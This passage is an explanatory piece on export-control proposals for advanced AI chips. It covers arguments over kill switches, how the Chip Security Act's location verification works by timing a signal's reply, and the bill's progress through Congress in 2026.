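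A denial can't fully settle the question, because a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier can't easily rule out a hidden circuit by inspecting a finished chip. The bank in the earlier example couldn't rule out a hidden rule in its classifier either. A switch required by American law would be worse for sales, because the buyer would know it was there. The Chinese government would see it as a backdoor under foreign control, even if the American government saw it as a safeguard.

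Nvidia is right that a kill switch gives attackers another target. A thief who got the keys to a universal switch could turn off data centres around the world, and encryption would not prevent it. But this is a less convincing argument against all hardware controls. CNAS (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a reliable control that protects customers' privacy and helps to deter theft. However, the Secure Enclave mostly serves the device's owner, whereas an owner has a strong reason to try to defeat a licence that a foreign government can refuse to renew.

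Advocates of chip security reply that their current proposal contains no kill switch. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify the location of advanced AI chips, to keep smugglers from diverting them to China. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill says it does not require any mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

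One way to verify a location is to send the chip a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after a time *t* can be at most

*d* = *ct*/2

away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within half a millisecond puts the chip no more than 75 kilometres from the server that sent the signal. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The reply also has to carry proof that it came from that particular chip, or another device close to the server could answer in its place. The Action Fund says that existing chips could do this with a software update and that it would give a location accurate to about 50 miles (80 kilometres).

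The location check shows the exporter that a chip may be in the wrong place, but it can't turn the chip off. A smuggler could disconnect the chip from the network and keep using it, although the missing replies would be a warning.

CyberScoop's opinion piece claims that the Chip Security Act mandates a kill switch, but this conflicts with the wording the Action Fund quotes. The worry still has some basis. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the bill would have the Commerce Department study whether chips need further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch. The study would not itself require one, but foreign buyers may see it as a first step toward a requirement.

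### Where chip legislation stands

The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that a House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

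By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other measures to limit China's access to chips and the machines that make them, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). Support grew that month after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

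Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include all three measures in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed on-site audits and certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips, methods that would suit data centres with no outside network connection.

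On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where the processors are for US government audits.
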